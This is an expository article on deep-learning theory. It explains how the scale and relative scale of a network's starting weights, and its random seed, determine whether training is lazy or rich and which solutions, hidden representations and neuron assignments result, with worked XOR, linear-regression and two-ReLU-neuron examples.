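# How initialization scale and symmetry breaking shape the algorithms a neural network learns

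## How training starts, and what counts as a different mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. The weights' values before the first step are the network's initialization, and they are nearly always chosen at random.

Two networks with the same design and training data can begin from different random numbers, or from larger and smaller ones, and both can end up giving good answers. The starting numbers might affect only how long training takes, or they might also determine which internal method the network uses. This matters for interpretability, the research field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, because researchers often study a single network. If its method depends on the random draw,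 the next network trained on the same data may not use it.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The simplest network with an interesting interior has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's result then counts towards the output with an output weight a:

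f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here w₁ is the list of all input weights of neuron 1. A neuron's feature is the pattern of inputs it responds to.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, for example the average squared difference from the right answers. Its gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. In the usual version, given in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), the new weights are the old weights minus η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate and the gradient is computed from a small batch of examples. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Proofs mostly use gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

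Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the limiting case of very weak decay and unlimited training time. Training first minimizes the loss, then shrinks the weights as far as possible without raising the loss. So a network can keep changing internally after its answers on the training examples have settled.

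### Scale, relative scale and seed

The usual recipe draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) call this LeCun initialization in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The square root is needed because a neuron adds n random terms, and the variance of their sum grows in proportion to n. Giving the weights variance 1/n cancels that growth, so signals don't grow or shrink as they pass through the layers.

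With 256 inputs, the recipe gives a standard deviation of 0.0625. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes what happens with smaller and larger values in a classifier with ten hidden layers of width 256. At a standard deviation of 0.01, accuracy after ten epochs of training is still 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. At 1, the numbers overflow after one update. If we ignore the activation function, each layer multiplies the typical signal by 16 times the standard deviation, so ten layers shrink it to about a hundred-millionth of its original size at 0.01 and enlarge it about a trillionfold at 1.

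Training works from a wide range of starting weights between those failures, and an experimenter can vary three things within that range. The initialization scale is the typical size of the starting weights, usually given as their standard deviation. The relative scale is how large one layer's starting weights are compared with the next layer's. The seed is the number that determines the random draw of the weights, and often the order of the training examples too.

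Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) define the two kinds of scale separately in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. In their model, each input passes through a first-layer weight w and a second-layer weight v. The overall scale is w² + v², and the relative scale is (w² − v²)/(w² + v²), which runs from −1 to 1. They show that in this model the relative scale does not affect the solution that a first round of training selects. But it changes the hidden weights, and through them the solution that a second round selects on a new task. Networks that start differently can therefore give the same answers after the first round while having different hidden weights.

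### Two symmetries

Some changes to the weights, called symmetries, leave the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these symmetries for common network building blocks, and two of them matter here.

One symmetry is permutation. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their input and output weights, only reorders the terms in the sum that makes up the output, so the output stays the same. A layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

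The other symmetry is rescaling. For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the output unchanged. For example, a neuron with input weights 1 and 2 and output weight 6 is equivalent to one with input weights 3 and 6 and output weight 2, if neither has a bias. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, while rescaling fails for S-shaped ones such as sigmoid and tanh.

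Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the rescaling direction, which means a·∂L/∂a = w·∂L/∂w (with the bias counted among the input weights). Under gradient flow, a² changes at the rate −2a·∂L/∂a and the squared length of w at the rate −2w·∂L/∂w. These rates are equal, so the imbalance between the layers, a² − |w|², keeps its starting value throughout training. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) builds its analysis of relative scale on this conserved difference. In practice, finite steps and random batches disturb the difference a little, and weight decay shrinks it steadily towards zero.

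### Why the start has to be random

Suppose two ReLU neurons start with the same input weights w, bias b and output weight a. If the loss is half the squared error and the output on a training example x is too high by r, the gradient for the output weight is r·ReLU(w·x + b). The gradient for the input weights is r·a·x if the neuron is active and zero if it is not. These gradients depend only on r, x and the neuron's own weights and bias, which are the same for the two neurons, so the neurons receive the same update and stay identical at every step. Together they compute the same function as one neuron with twice the output weight, and a layer of a thousand such copies is no more capable than a single neuron.

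*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) illustrates this with a network whose weights all start at zero, and suggests drawing the weights independently at random as perhaps the simplest fix. With ReLU, the all-zero start is worse than a layer of copies, because both gradients above are zero and the hidden neurons never change. Random batches do not help, because every copy receives the same batch. Dropout can make the copies differ, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, because it switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

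Symmetry breaking is the process by which units that start alike, or nearly alike, come to behave differently. It requires some difference between the units, and random starting weights are a dependable source of that difference but not the only one. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) includes experiments on ConstNet, a network that starts out symmetrical, with only hardware noise (the tiny, unrepeatable rounding differences of parallel computation) to separate its channels. The paper reports that this noise was sometimes enough, but sometimes acted too slowly for the network to recover within 200 epochs.

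The initial weights also determine which neuron learns which feature. The weights of all neurons in a layer are drawn from the same distribution, so before the draw, each neuron is equally likely to end up with a given feature. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) says that separate runs often learn essentially the same set of features and differ mainly by a permutation, which the initialization determines. If this were always true, the seed would only affect which neuron learns each feature.

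### Lazy and rich training

The effect of scale appears even in a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product. Both weights start at s, so the output starts at s², and training must raise it by 1. The two weights get equal gradients and stay equal, so each ends at √(s² + 1).

With s = 10, the output has to rise from 100 to 101. Each weight moves from 10 to about 10.05, a change of 0.5%. With s = 0.1, the output has to rise from 0.01 to 1.01, and each weight moves from 0.1 to about 1.005, a tenfold increase.

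This matters because the effect of changing each weight depends on the other weight. A small increase in a raises the output by b times as much. At s = 10, b hardly changes during training, so a linear approximation made at the start stays accurate to the end. The required increase it gives is 0.05 per weight, which brings the true output to 101.0025. At s = 0.1, the same approximation is useless. The required increase it gives is 5 per weight, which would bring both weights to 5.1 and the true output to about 26.

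Training at s = 10 is in the lazy regime, where weights move little relative to their size and internal features stay nearly as they began. Training at s = 0.1 is in the rich regime, also called feature learning, where weights change substantially and internal features adapt to the task. Under gradient flow, the error in this model shrinks at a relative rate of a² + b². In the lazy case, that rate stays close to 200, so the error declines exponentially. In the rich case, the rate climbs from 0.02 to 2.02, so training begins very slowly and then speeds up.

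a² + b² is a simple case of the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. For two inputs, the kernel multiplies the output's sensitivity to each weight at one input by its sensitivity to the same weight at the other, then sums over all weights. This gives how much a training step on one example changes the output at another. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, with the usual scaling of the weights, the kernel settles to a fixed value at the start and stays there during training. Such a network behaves like a linear method with untrained features.

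*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this behavior lazy training and traced it to scale, though it had looked like an effect of width. If nearly any smooth model's output starts near zero, multiplying that output by a large factor makes training lazy at any width. For the squared loss, the paper gives a test based on κ, which is the distance from the starting output to the target, times the model's curvature, divided by the square of the model's sensitivity. Lazy training is guaranteed when κ is far below 1. In the two-weight model, κ is 1/(2s²), so it is 0.005 at s = 10 and 50 at s = 0.1.

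The distance in that formula matters because large weights make training lazy only if they do not also create a large starting error. If the target had been an output of 1 regardless of the starting output, the model at s = 10 would have had to reduce its output from 100 to 1, κ would have been about 0.5, and each weight would have shrunk tenfold. Experimenters therefore often cancel the starting output, for instance by pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output weight.

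The regime can affect which features a network learns and how it responds to new data, as well as how fast it trains. Chizat and colleagues trained ReLU networks on data from a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. When the starting weights were small, the neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions. When they were large, the neurons barely moved, yet the network fitted the training data just as well. In networks with 100 inputs, the error on new data grew with the starting scale.

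Their image experiments support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. A widened VGG-11, a standard image classifier, reached 89.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. But the lazy version also classified only 61% of its training images correctly, so some of the gap arises because it failed to fit the training data.

Simon and colleagues treat the division into lazy and rich training, and its dependence on initialization scale, as a central finding of the theory of very wide networks. Later work extended this finding to networks of ordinary width. Even an infinitely wide network learns features if its final layer's weights shrink like 1/width instead of 1/√width, so width alone does not force lazy training. They add that researchers still dispute what feature learning is, and agree only that it requires the hidden activity on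 a given input to change from its starting value. According to Lavie and colleagues, initialization scale, learning rate and width together determine whether a very wide network is lazy or rich. The rule that large weights mean lazy training therefore applies when comparing networks that are otherwise alike.

The relative scale of the weights also matters. If the two-weight model starts at a = 10 and b = 0.1 and its output rises from 1 to 2, b doubles while a grows by about 0.015%, because training conserves a² − b². The sum a² + b² stays near 100, so the straight-line approximation holds even though one weight has doubled.

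In a ReLU network, whether the features change during training depends on which layer's weights start larger. If the output weights start large and the input weights small, the input weights change fastest and the neurons turn to new directions. If the input weights start larger, the output weights fit the data and the features stay fixed. Kunin and colleagues demonstrated both outcomes at the same small overall scale. The neurons aligned closely with the teacher network's when the output weights started large, but did not align when those weights started small.

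### Five levels of difference

"A different mechanism" can mean several things, and a small task helps to separate them. Exclusive-or, or XOR, has two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough. Here are three ways to do it by hand:

- the difference network: ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)
- the ones-counter: ReLU(p + q) − 2·ReLU(p + q − 1)
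- the zeros-counter: ReLU(2 − p − q) − 2·ReLU(1 − p − q)

All three networks are right on all four inputs. The difference network measures the gap between p and q. The ones-counter's output rises until the count of ones reaches one and then falls back, and the zeros-counter's output does the same with the count of zeros.

| Level | What differs between two trained networks | Example in XOR |
|---|---|---|
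| Speed or path | How long training takes, or what it passes through on the way | Two runs both reach the difference network, one of them much later |
| Allocation | How a learned feature is divided among neurons or other units | ReLU(p − q) sits in neuron 1 after one run and in neuron 2 after another |
| Equivalent features | Which of several interchangeable features the network uses | Ones-counter or zeros-counter |
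| Algorithm | The method, with the same answers on familiar inputs | Ones-counter or difference network |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The answers on kinds of input that were absent from training | At p = q = ½ the ones-counter gives 1 and the difference network gives 0 |

Two networks that differ only in the speed or path of their training end up with the same mechanism. If they differ only in allocation, the mechanism is still the same up to relabelling, but a feature may not be in the same neuron after retraining with another seed. If they learn different but equivalent features, a general description of one network ("it counts") also fits the other, but a specific description ("it counts ones") does not. It is natural to say that the networks work differently only when they differ at the algorithm level or beyond. Claims about circuits in language models, the small sets of components that account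 for a behaviour, can hold or fail at any of these levels.

Reaching one level does not imply reaching those below it. Two networks can use different algorithms and still agree on every possible input. Networks that use the same algorithm can disagree on unfamiliar inputs because a slope is steeper in one of them. Whether two networks are equivalent also depends on the range of inputs considered. The two counters agree for all p and q between 0 and 1, but at p = q = 2 the ones-counter gives −2 and the zeros-counter gives 0.

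Even small networks can learn different functions for the same task when they start from different random initializations. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent on XOR from random initializations and obtained six distinct two-neuron ReLU solutions. These fall into two families, which solve the task with different functions.

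In the same work, Theiss and colleagues show that a popular way to compare networks can be misleading. The method records each network's hidden activity for each input, tabulates how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs, and correlates the two networks' tables. They built networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables, and others that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones. This is easy to do by adding a neuron with an output weight of zero, which doesn't affect the network's output, and then duplicating it or enlarging its input weights until it dominates the table. Wider networks leave more room for such neurons.

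These are deliberate constructions that show what is possible but don't measure how far ordinary training moves networks toward such cases. In principle, the problem can be avoided by comparing only the versions of a function with the smallest sum of squared weights. These versions have no idle neurons, and under conditions that all six XOR solutions meet, they all have the same similarity table. Weight decay pushes networks toward these versions, so activity comparisons should be safer between networks trained for a long time with weight decay than between networks trained without it.

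## Linear models in which the starting scale selects the solution

A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. When it has more inputs than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the training examples exactly but give different answers on other examples. Training ends at one of these sets, and in some linear models a formula gives that solution for every starting scale.

### Regression with squared weights

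Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model whose output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

β_i = u_i² − v_i²

The model can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent adjusts u and v instead of β. The model is equivalent to a two-layer network in which each hidden neuron receives one input and has input and output weights of equal size. Every u_i and v_i starts at the initialization scale α, so every coefficient starts at zero and a large α doesn't increase the initial error.

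Suppose there is one training example (x, y), the loss is half the squared error, and r is the output minus y. The gradient is 2r·x_i·u_i for u_i and −2r·x_i·v_i for v_i. Each weight therefore grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, and gradient flow gives

u_i = α·e^(c·x_i/2) and v_i = α·e^(−c·x_i/2)

Here c is −4 times the error r accumulated over training, and it is the same for every input. Squaring and subtracting gives

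β_i = α²·(e^(c·x_i) − e^(−c·x_i)) = 2α²·sinh(c·x_i)

Training stops when c reaches the value that makes the fit exact. For example, if x = (1, 2) and y = 2, any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit exactly. Then c must satisfy α²·(sinh c + 2·sinh 2c) = 1, which gives c ≈ 0.196 at α = 1, 2.28 at α = 0.1 and 4.60 at α = 0.01.

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Output at the new input (3, −1) |
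|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (limit) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.800 | 1.197 | 0.379 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.915 | 1.048 | −0.662 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1.005 | −0.965 |
| Very small (limit) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All of these models output exactly 2 on the training example, but their outputs at (3, −1) differ even in sign. This happens because u₁ and u₂ grow exponentially during training. At α = 0.01, u₁ grows tenfold and u₂ a hundredfold, because the second input is twice as large, which doubles the exponent. The second coefficient then produces nearly all of the output. At α = 1, u₁ grows by 10% and u₂ by 22%, so both inputs contribute.

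With any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest value of

Q(β) = Σ α²·q(β_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

The proof uses the derivative of Q with respect to β_i, which is arcsinh(β_i/2α²). By the formula for β_i, this equals c·x_i at the end of training. The derivatives are therefore proportional to the inputs, which is the condition for a minimum of Q among the exact fits, so no change that keeps the fit exact can lower Q.

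For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. When α is large, β_i/α² is small, so minimizing Q amounts to minimizing the sum of squared coefficients. For large z, q(z) grows roughly like |z|·log|z|. When α is tiny, Q is therefore close to log(1/α²) times the sum of absolute values, and minimizing that sum tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. These limits are the model's lazy and rich regimes, respectively.

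Woodworth and colleagues also worked out which exact fit has weights nearest the starting weights. This fit matches the solution that training finds in both limits of the starting scale, but differs from it at scales in between.

### How small the start must be, and what the random draw still decides

The small-α limit can be much harder to reach than the large-α limit. The scale needed to approximate the smallest sum of squares grows only as a power of the accuracy required, but approximating the smallest sum of absolute values may require an exponentially small α. The example above is favourable because one input is twice the other, so β₁ shrinks in proportion to α. With x = (1, 1.1) and y = 1.1, the sparse solution is again (0, 1), but α = 0.01, which an experimenter could easily call small, gives about (0.32, 0.71). Bringing β₁ down to 0.01 takes an α of about 10⁻¹¹.

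If cubes or higher powers replace the squares, as in a network with three or more layers, the limits stay the same but α need only be polynomially small. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies deep models of this kind, and general two-layer ones, as the starting weights approach zero.

So far every weight has started at the same value. If the weights for input i start at α·s_i instead, the large-scale limit minimizes the sum of β_i²/s_i². In the example, doubling the starting weights of the first input changes the large-scale solution from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5) but leaves the small-scale solution at (0, 1). The random draw of the starting weights therefore affects the function learned in the lazy regime, and this effect disappears as α shrinks.

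Small initial weights remove the influence of the random draw only when one solution has a smaller sum of absolute values than the rest. If two inputs are identical in the training data, every split of the coefficient between them (with both parts positive) has the same sum. The formula for β_i then gives β₁/β₂ = s₁²/s₂² at every scale, however small, so the split still depends on the seed.

Woodworth and colleagues found an extreme dependence on the random initialization when they trained a two-layer linear model to fill in missing table entries. Each row and column of a 10-by-10 table had its own number, each entry was the product of its row's and column's numbers, and the model was trained on 60 of the 100 entries. The outcome depended on the squared initialization scale, α², times the width of the hidden layer. The model recovered the missing entries when this product was far below 1,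 but when it was far above 1, its predictions for them stayed at their random starting values. A new seed would therefore have filled them in differently.

Small starting weights favor the sparse solution. If only r of d inputs matter, this solution needs on the order of r·log d examples to predict well, compared with roughly d for the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. But training starts more slowly when the weights are close to zero, because the point where they are all zero is a saddle.

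The contrast carries over to some nonlinear networks. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden neurons to 100% training accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test error was about 1.4% at up to twice the standard initialization scale and about 2.4% at 50 times the standard scale or more. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%, so the networks with large starting weights gained little from training the hidden layer. The standard scale was close to the edge of the lazy regime. They also fitted a curve through a few points with a wide ReLU network. Small starting weights gave straight lines between the points, while large ones gave smooth curves whose shape depended on the relative scale of the layers.

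### The same function with a different hidden layer

The starting scale changes the function that the regression model learns. If a two-layer linear network has enough data to determine its function, the starting scale can still change the hidden layer, but not the function.

Two networks can copy any pair of numbers p and q perfectly to their outputs while representing them differently in their hidden layers. In one network, hidden neuron 1 holds p and hidden neuron 2 holds q. In the other, neuron 1 holds p + q and neuron 2 holds q, and the output layer subtracts to recover p. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first network's hidden activity patterns are at right angles, while the second network's have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Someone examining the hidden layers would conclude that the second network represents the two inputs as related.

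*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks and identifies when the hidden activity stops being arbitrary. If a network only has to fit the training data, the similarities between its hidden activity patterns are almost arbitrary. In one demonstration, the hidden activity for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. Also requiring the smallest overall input-output function doesn't change this, because that restricts the product of the two layers but not the hidden layer itself.

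The training data alone determine the similarity table if we instead require either the smallest sum of squared weights or the smallest combined size of the hidden activity and the output weights. The hidden layer can still rotate, so individual neurons may look unstructured. The two requirements give different tables unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the copying example, the squared weights sum to 4 in the first network and 6 in the second, so only the first network meets the requirement on squared weights.

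Linear regression, like similarity tables, can mislead when used to compare networks. When Braun and colleagues used it to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, success depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

They also found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards the structured solutions. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, since both depend only on the overall function. They took ReLU networks trained on MNIST from small weights and modified them without changing the function, by adding idle neurons, duplicating existing ones or rescaling them. Under weight noise, test error rose faster in the modified networks than in the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

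Braun and colleagues analyze every optimal solution, regardless of how a network might reach it. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues had shown in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), using exact formulas, that the solution gradient flow reaches depends on the relative scale. They assumed that the imbalance between the layers is the same number λ in every hidden direction, positive if the second layer is larger. Gradient flow conserves this imbalance, as in the ReLU case.

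A linear task splits into independent components, each with a strength s. (These are the singular values of the matrix the network has to learn.) At the end of training, the squared strength of a component is

√(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in the first layer, and √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2 in the second

The product of the two layers' squared strengths is always s², so the function is the same for every λ. For components of strength 3 and 1, λ = 0 gives squared strengths of 3 and 1 in the first layer, and the hidden layer reflects the task. With λ = −20, they are 20.4 and 20.0, so the first layer passes both components on almost equally and the hidden layer shows little trace of the task. With λ = 20, they are 0.44 and 0.05, so the task structure is present in the first layer, but at a small scale.

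With λ = 0, the network ends with a structured hidden layer whatever the overall scale. This result requires the two layers to match in every direction. Large independent random draws do not match, so the result is consistent with the rule that large weights make training lazy. When Dominé and colleagues started both layers from large random weights, the hidden layer ended without task structure. The relative scale also changes the learning curve, which is S-shaped near λ = 0 and close to exponential when |λ| is large.

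Whether this counts as a different mechanism is debatable. Each component passes through the same two multiplications, with more of the gain in one layer or the other, which is a smaller difference than using another algorithm. The difference becomes visible when training continues. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new feature of one item. Networks with λ at zero or above extended the feature to other items according to the hierarchy, while networks with a dominant first layer did not.

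### A start that changes only the path

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) describe a case in *How are linear representations learned?* where the initialization scale changes the hidden layer during training but not its final structure. They study items with a shape (square or circle) and a colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average hidden activity for red circles from that for red squares gives a shape direction for red items, and the same subtraction gives one for blue items. The abstraction score is the cosine between these two directions. A score of 1 means that the network represents shape the same way for both colours. The score matters in interpretability because a simple classifier trained to read shape from red items works better on blue items when the score is high.

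The score is lowered by an interaction component, the part of the hidden activity that depends on the combination of shape and colour. If ν is the strength of this component divided by the strength of the shape component, the score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). When the initial weights are small, both components grow exponentially. If shape is the stronger signal in the data, the shape component grows faster, so ν falls towards zero and the score approaches 1. Growth of the shape component then slows as the network solves that part of the task, the interaction component catches up, and the score declines.

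The final score depends only on the data:

(1 − √(ν_x·ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the corresponding ratios in the inputs and in the target outputs. If their product is 0.25, for example, the final score is 1/3. For networks that start below the final score, Yang and colleagues proved that the peak falls steadily as the starting scale rises. It approaches 1 for tiny starting weights and the final score itself for huge ones. In small convolutional image networks, averaged over 20 seeds, the peak also fell as the starting weights grew.

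In this model, the starting weights affect only the path, if training continues long enough. The time spent near the peak grows with the logarithm of 1/scale, so it has no upper limit as the starting weights shrink. Two runs of the same length but different starting scales could therefore stop at very different scores, and a researcher who examined only the finished networks might mistake this for a lasting difference in what they had learned.

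The result is compatible with the dependence on relative scale that Dominé and colleagues found, because Yang and colleagues assume the output layer is at its best setting at every moment. This assumption corresponds to the limit in which the output layer learns much faster than the hidden layer, and it leaves no initial imbalance for training to conserve.

### Pretraining as a starting point

Developers often train a network on a broad task first (pretraining) and then on a narrower one (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, so the same mathematics applies. Anguita and colleagues worked this out for a version of the squared-weights model with separate weights for the first and second layers. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they set the output back to zero while keeping what the first layer had learned, and reset the second layer to a chosen size.

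Fine-tuning then minimizes the same kind of Q as before, except that each coefficient has its own effective starting scale. If the second layer is reset to zero, this scale is given by

α_i² = ½·C·(1 + ρ)·(1 + √(1 + (b_i/C)²))

where C is the overall scale before pretraining, ρ is the relative scale (here negative when the second layer starts larger), and b_i is the coefficient that pretraining learned. Inputs that were useful in pretraining get a larger effective scale, and so a smaller penalty in fine-tuning.

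Suppose three networks learn the same coefficients, (1, 0), in pretraining with C = 0.001, and are then fine-tuned on the earlier example, x = (1, 2) and y = 2. If the layers started equal (ρ = 0), the network ends at about (1.97, 0.02), so it keeps relying on the first input. If the second layer's weights started 14 times as large as the first layer's (ρ = −0.99), it ends at (1.08, 0.46). With a ratio of 141 (ρ = −0.9999), it ends at (0.15, 0.92), close to the sparse solution that a fresh network finds from small weights.

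Anguita and colleagues prove that there is a tradeoff between feature reuse and sparsity. As the effective scales shrink, Q approaches the sum of absolute values, which doesn't depend on the scales, so a network fully biased toward sparse solutions has no bias toward its old features. They find that an intermediate setting works best when the new task needs only some of those features.

They tested the theory on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image set and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Shrinking the starting weights of the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the starting weights reduced it. Both effects are in the direction the theory predicts, though the order among individual settings was not always consistent. The experiment also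 did not control how many features the tasks shared, which the theory's predictions depend on.

### What linear models cannot show

Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator, which is simple enough to solve and gives intuition about harder systems. They also ask that a theory of learning be explicit about where it fails, and some of the results above fail once neurons are nonlinear. In a linear network with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, a large imbalance in either direction makes training lazy. Kunin and colleagues found that large output weights in a ReLU network lead to rapid feature learning instead. When the targets have no interaction component, the linear formula gives a final abstraction score of 1 whatever the inputs, but for wide ReLU networks Yang and colleagues derive a score that can fall towards −1 when the interaction component dominates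 the inputs.

Linearity also limits these models. The squared-weights model ties each hidden neuron to one input, so its neurons cannot turn towards new directions. A fully connected linear network can learn directions, but its whole function is still a single matrix. Once the training examples cover every input direction, an exact fit determines the network's output for every possible input. Two linear networks that fit the same data exactly can differ only on inputs with a component in a direction the data left out.

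No linear model can compute XOR, even with a constant added. Its outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same sum as its outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the correct outputs sum to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The ones-counter and the difference network can compute XOR only because ReLU neurons are active on some inputs and inactive on others.

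## Two ReLU neurons that start alike and then divide the work

Two ReLU neurons can compute XOR only if they come to respond to different inputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, worked out how this happens in about the smallest network that allows it. A fixed teacher network computes

f*(x) = ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x)

where v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and the angle α between them is at most 90°. A student network of the same form starts from small weights w₁ and w₂ and learns to copy the teacher by gradient flow. Both output weights stay fixed at 1. The inputs have d components drawn from a normal distribution, and the loss is half the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, so there is no finite training set.

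When the weight vectors of the two teacher neurons are at right angles, we can choose coordinates in which the teacher computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the sum of the positive parts of the first two inputs. The student has to end up with one neuron for each term.

### Both neurons first turn the same way

The two directions that matter are the one midway between the teachers and the splitting direction, which runs from one teacher to the other. An input's positions along them are s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

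The teacher's output rises with s on average but has no such trend in t, because swapping x₁ and x₂ reverses the sign of t and leaves the output unchanged. The output still depends on the size of t, since the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give 1 while (0, 0) gives 0. The signal is therefore linear along the midway direction but only quadratic along the splitting direction.

While the student's weights are tiny, its output is close to zero, so the error is almost equal to the teacher's output. Each neuron's gradient then depends on how well its own activity matches that output, and hardly at all on the other neuron. In high dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to both teacher neurons, and at such angles the linear signal dominates. It pulls both student neurons towards the direction midway between the teacher neurons. They turn quickly because an update of a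 given size rotates a short weight vector more than a long one.

Li and colleagues proved that, for teacher neurons up to about 127.5° apart, the neuron of a fixed length that best matches the teacher's output points midway between them. Nothing at this stage of training would therefore make the student neurons specialize.

The linear signal along the splitting direction is zero because the two teacher neurons have equal output weights. If the weights were c₁ and c₂, the average of t times the output would be (c₁ − c₂)·sin(α/2)/2, which is zero only when c₁ = c₂. Unequal weights would create a linear signal, but it would pull both student neurons the same way, shifting their common direction without separating them.

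### Growth to a saddle

Once both neurons point midway, only their lengths change. Their total length R grows at the rate R₊ − R, where

R₊ = (2/π)·((π − α/2)·cos(α/2) + sin(α/2))

For teachers at right angles, R₊ is about 1.51. Starting near zero, the total gets within 1% of this value in about 4.6 units of time, and then growth stops. The difference between the two neurons' lengths stays constant, so neurons that began small end up nearly equal in length, at about 0.755 each.

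The student now computes 1.51·ReLU(s), which is the best a single neuron could do. At (1, 1) it gives 2.14 where the teacher gives 2, and at (1, 0) it gives 1.07 where the teacher gives 1. At (1, −1) it gives 0 where the teacher gives 1. The loss has fallen from 0.659 to 0.089, so most of the improvement comes before the neurons differ in any useful way.

This point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. To find that direction, we can move neuron 1 a small distance δ along the splitting direction and neuron 2 the same distance the other way. The two changes cancel where s is clearly positive, because both neurons are active, and nothing changes where s is clearly negative, because both are off.

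The exceptions are inputs near the boundary s = 0. At (1, −1), neuron 1 now switches on and contributes 1.41δ towards the missing 1. At (−1, 1), neuron 2 does the same. The improvement on each such input is proportional to δ, and so is the share of inputs close enough to the boundary to benefit. The loss therefore falls in proportion to δ², which is why the gradient at δ = 0 is zero even though separating the neurons lowers the loss.

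Working out the average gives a drop of μδ², where

μ = 4·sin(α/2)/(π·R₊)

At right angles, μ is about 0.596. Separating the neurons along a direction that the teacher ignores also lowers the loss, because one of them again switches on near the boundary, but the growth rate in that direction is half as large.

### A tiny difference and its sign

Near the saddle, a small separation a along the splitting direction grows as a·exp(μt). Growing from one millionth to one tenth, a factor of 100,000, takes ln(100,000)/μ ≈ 11.5/μ, or about 19 units of time. That is roughly four times as long as the growth to the saddle took, and the loss hardly changes for nearly all of it. Over the same period, a separation along an ignored direction grows only about 300-fold.

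The sign of a determines which neuron matches which teacher. If neuron 1 starts a millionth towards v₁, it ends at v₁ and neuron 2 ends at v₂. If it starts a millionth the other way, the two swap. A change of two millionths in the starting weights can therefore send each neuron to the opposite end of the splitting direction. The two trained networks differ only in how their neurons are labelled, and the seed has affected only that labelling.

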